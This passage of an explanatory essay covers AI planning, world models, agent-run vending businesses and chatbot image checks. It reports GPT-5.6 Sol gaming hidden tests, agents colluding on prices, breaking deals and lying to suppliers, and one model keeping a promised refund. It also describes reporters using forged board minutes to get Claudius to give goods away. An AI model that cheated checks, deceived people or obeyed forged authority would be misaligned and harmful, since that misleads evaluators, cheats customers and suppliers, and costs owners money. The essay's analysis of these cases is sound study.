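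The evidence for foresight is weaker, because mistakes have serious consequences in few of METR's tasks. An agent that can run its program, read the error message and try again may reach a good design by trial and error. This is a sensible way to write software, but it would fail in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Some planning is still hard to avoid in a task like the payment program. How the program stores transactions at the start determines whether it can recognise a duplicate later, and an agent that never considered this would spend much of its effort rewriting code. The pass-or-fail score does not distinguish an agent that anticipated the problem from one that rewrote its code repeatedly.

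GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is clearer evidence of planning ahead. A trial submission that exposes the hidden tests earns nothing by itself and is useful only for what the model can do afterwards, so the model made it to prepare for a later step. This holds whether or not the model could have solved the task honestly.

Researchers could separate foresight from persistence by recording the plan an agent writes at the start and measuring how much of it the agent ends up following, or by giving agents jobs in which an early choice is hard to reverse. Simulated businesses involve such choices, since an agent can't recover money it spends on the wrong stock. Familiarity is another confounding factor, because a model trained on a great deal of software may be able to predict from the start how a given type of project usually unfolds. Testing agents on a game with unpublished rules removes that advantage.

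## Unfamiliar games and robots

The planning competition gave every model the full rules. But someone who starts an unfamiliar video game or cooks in a strange kitchen has to learn what her actions do by trying them. LeCun thinks LLMs are weakest in these situations. He told Gamble that acting intelligently requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, and that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this".

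### How a world model plans

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions inside the model, measures how far each predicted result is from the goal, and chooses the sequence that ends closest to it.

Suppose a robot finger moves along a ruler. At each step it can go one mark left, go one mark right or stay. The finger starts at mark 0 and a cup is at mark 1. If the finger moves onto the cup's mark, it pushes the cup one mark further. The goal is to have the cup at mark 2 and the finger back at 0. For each of the nine two-step plans, the table gives the finger's predicted distance from its goal plus the cup's predicted distance from its own.

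| First action | Then left | Then stay | Then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A system that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to push. Moving right puts the cup in the correct place but takes the finger away from its own goal, so the cost is 1, the same as for doing nothing. Looking two steps ahead, the system finds that "right, then left" brings the cost to 0. It carries out the first action, reads the ruler again and makes a new plan. If the cup has slid further than predicted, the new plan starts from where the cup really is.

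Ten steps would give 59,049 sequences. A real arm can move by any amount in any direction, so nobody can list all its options. Robot planners often use the cross-entropy method instead, which tries random sequences, keeps the best, tries more like them, and repeats.

LeCun regards this kind of search as the core of reasoning and calls an LLM's written working a "very, very inefficient" way to approach it. In the example, though, somebody supplied the rule about pushing, and learning such rules from experience is harder.

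### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released a test of this in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as 135 games from the foundation's own studio, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine rules the player discovered in earlier ones.

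Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two of the ten finished each one.

A program that tried everything would eventually win some games without understanding them, so the score depends on the number of actions. If a typical person who completed a level took *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model earns (*h* / *a*)² for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. Thinking does not lower the score, but the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last a third. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and finished nothing else would score 6.7%.

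The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so models were failing or wasting moves even on the opening levels, which are meant as tutorials. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in what the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

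The two harnesses differ in what information they keep between turns. In the Standard harness, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward but loses the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. The adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The foundation ran both at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
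| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning makes almost no difference. In the Standard harness it usually helps a lot, probably because the model loses its earlier reasoning and must work out much of the game again on every turn. In that harness, however, the "none" setting beats "low". One guess is that with hidden reasoning switched off, the model may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it keeps.

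The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the adapter supplies memory but no strategies, so Astra still had to discover the rules. By contrast, researchers designed another harness around three public games, with strategies built in. In an early trial with it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

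TNW is right that people misused the 99.9% figure. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. The 99.9% is still the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game and plan in it, since people also remember their thinking from one move to the next. The 62.7% measures how well the model can decide what to write down when it is about to forget everything else, which matters in long jobs.

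With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected even a model that could solve the games to need far more exploration than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, however, whereas the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

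### A world model made of notes

As it played, Astra kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it intended to make, in a shorthand it invented for the game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, fight and predict the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

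This is close to LeCun's proposed method of predicting consequences and searching through them, except that Astra wrote its world model in symbols. The result contradicts his claim that LLMs are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions. He also told Gamble that the true property of intelligence is solving new problems "you've not been trained to solve", and the private games come closer to that standard than most tests do. The result is also evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail such tests, although they had constantly renewed material in mind.

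OpenAI may have trained Astra on imitations of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code without being told it. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so such training would help more with the format than with the rules of a particular game.

LeCun has a better reply, that these games are made of symbols, like the coding and mathematics he already exempts. In ARC-AGI-3, each cell has exactly one of 16 colours, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and nothing moves while the player thinks. The games are partly spatial. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, recreated the logic of five of them in short strings of text to see how much of the difficulty was visual. The text versions were not exact, because some of the puzzles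 are spatial by nature. But a colour grid is still very different from a camera image.

### Why LeCun avoids predicting pixels

A person who balances a pen upright on her hand and lets go knows that it will fall, but not in which direction. A model that predicts every pixel of the next video frame has to predict a specific direction, as well as the position of every leaf on any tree in the background. LeCun says he spent about ten years failing with this approach. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding it, which is that much sensor data is unpredictable.

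His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an image into a set of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, predicts the representation of the next image. Developers train the networks to make this prediction accurate, which tends to make the encoder drop unpredictable details. The representation of the falling pen can record that the pen falls and leave out the direction.

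If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, its predictions would be perfect but useless. JEPA systems must prevent this collapse during training. Some take their targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, while others force the representations to spread out.

LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large LLM. This shows that text is not the only large source of training data. The child hasn't necessarily learnt more, though, because the estimate counts raw bytes, and much of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before.

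### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Meta's researchers tried this on real robots while LeCun was still at the company. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict the representation of what was missing. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by remote control. The video included the gripper's position in each frame, so the predictor could learn how each movement changed the scene. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded.

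The team tested the model on arms of the same type in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They gave the robot a photograph of the goal. For each possible movement, the planner measured how close the predicted representation came to that of the photograph. This works like the comparison in the ruler example, but with about 360,000 numbers instead of two. The arm made the movement that came closest, and the planner started again.

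For comparison, the researchers used Octo, which learns by copying human operators. They trained it further on the entire robot collection from which the 62 hours came. Each figure in the table is an average over ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
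| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The model did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. Its lead over Octo on most tasks is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, as a planner in one of the labs. It never managed to pick up and place an object. It took 4 minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many options. This supports LeCun's case against planning in pixels, at least on 2025 hardware.

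The robot tests are much weaker evidence of planning ahead. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems looked only one movement ahead. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two extra photographs, one showing the gripper holding the object and the other showing the object near its destination. The robot worked towards the first photograph for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. People had already divided the job into parts, and within each part the arm could keep moving closer to the position shown in the picture.

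Assran and colleagues say this is because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the model's errors accumulate the further ahead it predicts. LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, criticises LLMs for accumulating errors in the same way. A world model still has this problem even though it predicts representations instead of words. It can limit the errors by observing the world again after every movement, just as an LLM agent can by reading the result of each command.

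The robot was also sensitive to the position of the camera, and the team tried several by hand before it found one that worked.

### Longer plans in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 address the problem of looking further ahead. One comes from Meta, where work on JEPA continued after LeCun left. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), however, lists the paper as AMI Labs' own. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Each robot received a single photograph of the finished job and had to work out the steps to get there.

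The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. V-JEPA 2 had succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts at picking up and placing an object. The set-ups differ, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the extra photographs helped.

The models did get better at planning further ahead as their size and training increased. In a simulated task much like the one with the ruler, the arm had to push an object and end up where it began. No model succeeded with less than about 10²² calculations of training, around a hundred times what simple reaching required. Smaller models also tended to open the gripper by accident on the way to the goal. In another task, an appliance stood between the arm and its target, and at first some small models did better than larger ones. The larger models pulled ahead after training on their own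 predictions over ten steps instead of two.

Zholus and colleagues estimate that their prediction error is close to the lowest that the current data and training method allow. Further progress may therefore need better methods as well as larger models.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs, New York University and other institutions, divides a long plan into levels. LeCun illustrates the idea with a trip to Paris, which nobody plans one muscle movement at a time. The top level predicts in large steps and ignores fine detail. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, which plans in smaller steps, and the lowest level chooses the movements. The system therefore creates its own intermediate goals, whereas V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply them as photographs.

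The team's clearest success came in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. A three-level planner reached the goal 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level planner, and used less computation. Its upper levels kept track of where the robot was but lost the position of its legs, as LeCun's theory predicts. A version that used the same representation at all three levels did only about half as well, so both the abstraction and the division into stages helped.

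The result has limits. Four levels did no better than three in the maze. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, three levels did badly, probably because the training clips were too short. In the simulated handling tasks, the upper levels discarded little detail because nothing in those scenes changed much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also used recorded video from real robots, but they did not use the planner to control one.

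AMI Labs has promising research but little that can be compared with the best LLMs. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, found that by mid-November the company had announced neither a product nor benchmark results.

### Are LLMs useless on "real signals"?

According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun said at the 2026 RAISE Summit that "LLMs are completely useless, essentially" when it comes to real signals, such as video or industrial sensors. He thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot yet.

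Robots that run on language models are the most direct test of it. The dominant design is now the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a language model that can already process images and train it further on recordings of robots. Zholus and colleagues tested two such models, π0-FAST and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same three tasks as their own model.

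| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

π0.5 did the hardest of the three jobs about half the time, twice as often as the world model, so "completely useless" is too strong. But it never succeeded at the lifting task. It must be able to make the movement, because picking up an object and placing it elsewhere requires lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its robot training, which consisted mostly of picking and placing. That supports LeCun's complaint that such systems become familiar with certain requests without working out what they involve. A planner that compares predicted results with a photograph doesn't depend on the choice of verb.

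The comparison is loose, as Zholus and colleagues stress. A photograph of the finished job gives a robot far more information than a short instruction does, and it would be an unnatural way to give orders at home. The language-based models had extra training on recordings from this type of arm, while those recordings were only part of RoboJEPA's training. Because π0.5 goes straight from image to movement, its success is little evidence of whether it predicts anything, but it does suggest that a robot can do a short job without the explicit predictions that LeCun considers essential.

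Sceptics who limit their claim to text-only models can fairly object that a language model with a camera and thousands of robot recordings is no longer just an LLM, but few developers propose to run a robot on text alone. Assran and colleagues themselves connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests, including PerceptionTest, where it scored 84%. The encoder had learnt from video without any text, as LeCun recommends, and the language model used its output to answer the questions. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, calls the two approaches "complementary", according to FutureSearch.

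LeCun's claim is least challenged in the factories, power plants and chemical processes that AMI Labs hopes to control, because none of these tests covers them. Those systems run for months, and a bad decision can keep causing losses long afterwards. By contrast, a V-JEPA 2 robot finished picking up and placing a cup in 18 movements, and its operators could put the cup back and start again.

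## Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop tests both planning and the ability to tell real from fake, because a shopkeeper must order stock in advance and deal with people who may lie about their prices or identity. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put AI agents in charge of simulated vending machines, and later of real vending machines, a shop and a café.

### The first simulated vending machine

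*Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs founders Backlund and Petersson (2025), gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find wholesalers online, order by email and set prices. A second program stood in for a human worker and restocked the machine or collected cash when the agent told it to. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, with unsold stock counted at its wholesale price.

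Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000. It had to look up anything older in notes it had saved.

The simulation used a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o set a normal price, normal daily sales and how sensitive sales were to price. The simulation then adjusted sales for the price, weather, season, day of the week and variety on offer. The agent had to find a good price by trial and error. Suppose, for example, that a drink costs $1 wholesale and sells ten a day at $2, and that every 20 cents added to the price cuts sales by 1.5 a day. The daily profit is 10 × $1.00 = $10.00 at a price of $2.00, 8.5 × $1.20 = $10.20 at $2.20, and 7 × $1.40 = $9.80 at $2.40.

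Each model ran the business five times.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human volunteer, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The human score is a weak standard, because it comes from one volunteer who played once, for five hours. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best run it tracked each product's stock and daily sales and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the volunteer missed.

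Runs usually failed after the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, although they might come later in the day. When the second program found nothing to put in the machine, the agent treated this as a crisis. One Sonnet agent announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay it back. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages writing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

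The agents could have recovered by waiting a few hours and checking again. They misunderstood their present situation more than they lacked foresight, and they interpreted later events to fit their mistake. LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that mistakes are never repaired, and these runs came close to meeting that assumption. There were exceptions, such as a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that noticed the date on an old email more than 800 messages after giving up, restocked the machine and made sales again.

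Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up, and the correlation between the two dates across nine models was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory. Nine models are too few to rule out a connection, but a full memory was not the whole cause.

### A full year with dishonest suppliers

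Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or offer one thing and try to sell another. Honest suppliers bargain hard, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it handle these problems.

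A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, gives the agent's memory as 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what the model writes in a run.

The table's figures for the first two models come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The rest come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the September 2026 leaderboard.

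| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

In early 2025, every model used its tools less as the simulation went on, and most runs ended with a long period without sales. The best models now work at a steady rate all year. They also get good prices by bargaining or finding a better supplier. This is strong evidence against the claim that an LLM agent must lose track of its task over thousands of steps, at least when it has notes and reminders.

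The agents still miss most of the possible profit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having a person run the machine for a year. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

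A higher balance also doesn't always mean better planning, because agents are told that only the balance counts and can raise it dishonestly. According to TechRadar, Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money on the grounds that "every dollar matters". But Andon Labs reports that Astra, the model with the highest balance, never lied.

### Broken agreements between competing agents

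In a separate test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, but each keeps its own profits. In a series reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this competition, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. The business magazine Inc. Russia distinguishes the two tests and describes the first price agreement in detail.

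Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 but could win it nearly all the customers. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the managers of the simulation and asked them to punish Opus.

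Over the series, Opus broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, and was already planning to undercut the minimum prices while agreeing to them. Like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, this is evidence of planning, though of an undesirable kind.

When Andon Labs tested newer models in September, none of them fixed prices. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. But all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it claimed a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and a new supplier matched it.

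Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in view or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. These lies were not hallucinations, because the agents could tell the real price from the false one. The supplier that matched the false quote did not recognise it as false. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies in the original Vending-Bench, and if a language model still writes them, one model deceived another.

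Inc. Russia reported that the agents knew they were in a simulation. The researchers accept that the test provides individual observations more than a firm ranking of models by trustworthiness.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had an AI agent run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases of the small business, which began in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. In the first phase it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

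In the second phase, Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. But Anthropic had changed much more than the model:

- Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.
- It received a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
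- Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Prices and waiting times went up, but they became more realistic.
- A second agent, called Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a profit.
- A third agent, called Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set sales targets.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most, but it is less sure about Seymour, the AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

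Anthropic introduced the tools along with better models and never tested each change separately, so how much of the improvement came from the tools can't be determined. The customers' behaviour also changed, as staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

Claudius also remained naive. It and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

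### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses with human employees. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna is based on Claude and manages two people. The founders say they want to learn what agents can't yet do, not to build a chain of shops.

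Luna did much of the setup. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, but didn't always tell them it was an AI. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of an early report, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg article in Ukrainian. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day.

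Luna's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It scheduled too few people for the weekend rush and changed the rota only after a discussion with the team. It kept ordering candles when the shop already had too many. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) also reports missing price tags, an attempt to recruit someone in Afghanistan, and phone calls in which Luna claimed to have ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell.

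The Stockholm café, which opened in April, has a manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, one of the baristas, Kajetan Grzelczak, calls Mona a "surprisingly good" boss because it communicates well and lets him add items to the menu. But Mona sends messages late at night and doesn't always handle leave correctly, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

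Ordering was Mona's main weakness. Grzelczak set up a "wall of shame" for purchases that the café couldn't use, including 15 kilos of canned tomatoes. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

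Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its limited memory. That is a plausible explanation for the repeated orders, even though a full memory did not explain the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench. But forgetting can't explain why Mona bought tomatoes that no dish on its menu used. An accurate stock list would probably help more than a longer memory, because Mona could check it the way a human manager who forgets an order can check the shelf.

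| Date | The café's accounts |
|---|---|
| First week, April 2026 | 50 to 80 customers a day |
| By 12 May 2026 | $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent |
| November 2026 | fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The last row comes from *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), which also reports that on many days the café spends at least as much on the model's tokens as it takes from customers. The losses up to May included the high setup costs that any new café has. The November figures are more worrying because regular sales should have been supporting the café by then.

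These are only two businesses, and Andon Labs has no matching shop or café with a human manager. New cafés often lose money, so a loss doesn't show that a person would have done better. The unused tomatoes and missing bread are better evidence against Mona, because they would plainly be mistakes in any market.

### What a simulated year leaves out

In Vending-Bench, a formula generates customers for any machine with suitable stock at a reasonable price. A real café has to attract customers and persuade them to come back after the novelty has worn off. Perfect ordering wouldn't fix a café that gets fewer than ten purchases a day, and the simulation hardly tests the skills that might, such as choosing a location or winning regular customers.

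The simulation also has low fixed costs. Its machine costs $2 a day, compared with $250 for rent at Andon Market. A year of the simulation costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, both small compared with the balances those models earn. A café that sells a few coffees a day can't cover such costs as easily.

In the simulation, deliveries appear in the stock records automatically, but in a real shop somebody has to count the boxes, and an agent that can't see the room depends on what people tell it. Real workers also have shifts, days off and legal rights. At Andon Market the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, whose human team sorts out their pay if Luna cancels a shift. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in offices, which people may restock for a fee when an agent asks. Agents in real businesses therefore face harder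 problems than in the simulation, but they also get human help that isn't available there.

They also expose agents to people pretending to be the owner. The published list of hazards in Vending-Bench 2 doesn't include this kind of fake, though its simulated suppliers do lie about goods and prices.

### Forged authority

In November 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried this on Claudius. Anthropic had invited the newsroom to test a vending machine that used the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend. *To Vima* published an account by Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine.

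The first version of Claudius refused improper requests while only a few people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them talked it into a day of free goods after more than 140 messages. A colleague then cited a company rule he had made up, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and the shop gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

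The second version had the better model and Seymour Cash as its chief executive. It refused to cut prices for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document stating that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newspaper's employees, and fake minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two discussed it, Seymour accepted it and everything became free again.

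Claudius had been fooled similarly at Anthropic, though without a document. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for one option, and Claudius believed him. It then announced that another employee had been elected the real chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

An agent can compare a supplier's false price with other prices, but it may read forged board minutes carefully and find nothing wrong, because a real board could decide to give snacks away. Anyone can now use AI to make such minutes look official, as the reporter did.

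People who doubt an order can phone the supposed sender, or recognise a voice or a face. An LLM agent receives its owner's instructions, customers' messages and documents as one stream of tokens. Developers mark which parts come from whom and train models to give the owner's instructions priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, and enough contrary text can sometimes overcome it. For the same reason, an agent may obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page or email that its owner only wanted it to read for information.

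Seymour should have been a second check, but it wasn't independent because it used the same model as Claudius and heard about the board's decision from Claudius. Kambhampati's group met a similar problem when it asked GPT-4 to judge its own answers, so the group preferred an outside checker.

The newsroom test shows what determined people could do to one set-up in late 2025, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the models it provides to customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled its memory. Models have improved since then, and a newer one might have asked for proof.

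Even so, a shop need not depend on the model to recognise a forgery. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check each purchase. Prices had no similar safeguard. If the till had accepted a price of zero only from the owner's account, the snacks would not have become free even if the fake minutes had convinced both agents.

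## AI-generated pictures and videos

Someone who sees a striking picture online often has only the picture to judge by, and may ask a computer whether it is real. They could use a chatbot, which can look at images but was built mainly for other work, or a trained detector, which only estimates whether an image is fake. The two kinds of program are very different, so a failure by one is weak evidence about the other. In the newest large test, the models behind chatbots did better than the trained detectors.

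### Asking a chatbot

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own fact checks. It counted 39 major errors in five months. Its examples include a picture of a Ryanair window and images of the Artemis Moon programme, but the count also covers rumours about wars and royal quarrels. Material that needs a fact check is probably harder to judge than the average post, so the count can't be read as a general failure rate.

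Errors made after a fact check was published are harder to excuse, because a chatbot that can search the web only has to find the fact check and give it proper weight. Before a fact check exists, the chatbot has to judge the picture itself or trace where it came from.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested whether chatbots could identify AI-generated videos for the media analysis company NewsGuard. They took 20 false stories that had spread online and made a video of each with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora puts a moving logo on its videos, and the testers removed it with a free online tool. They asked each chatbot two questions about every video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". They also repeated the test with the logo left on. They counted a response as a failure if the chatbot accepted the video as real or declined to answer.

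| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Answers admitting it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

All three chatbots vouched for a video in which a Delta Air Lines employee throws a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. Grok attributed one video that still had its logo to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

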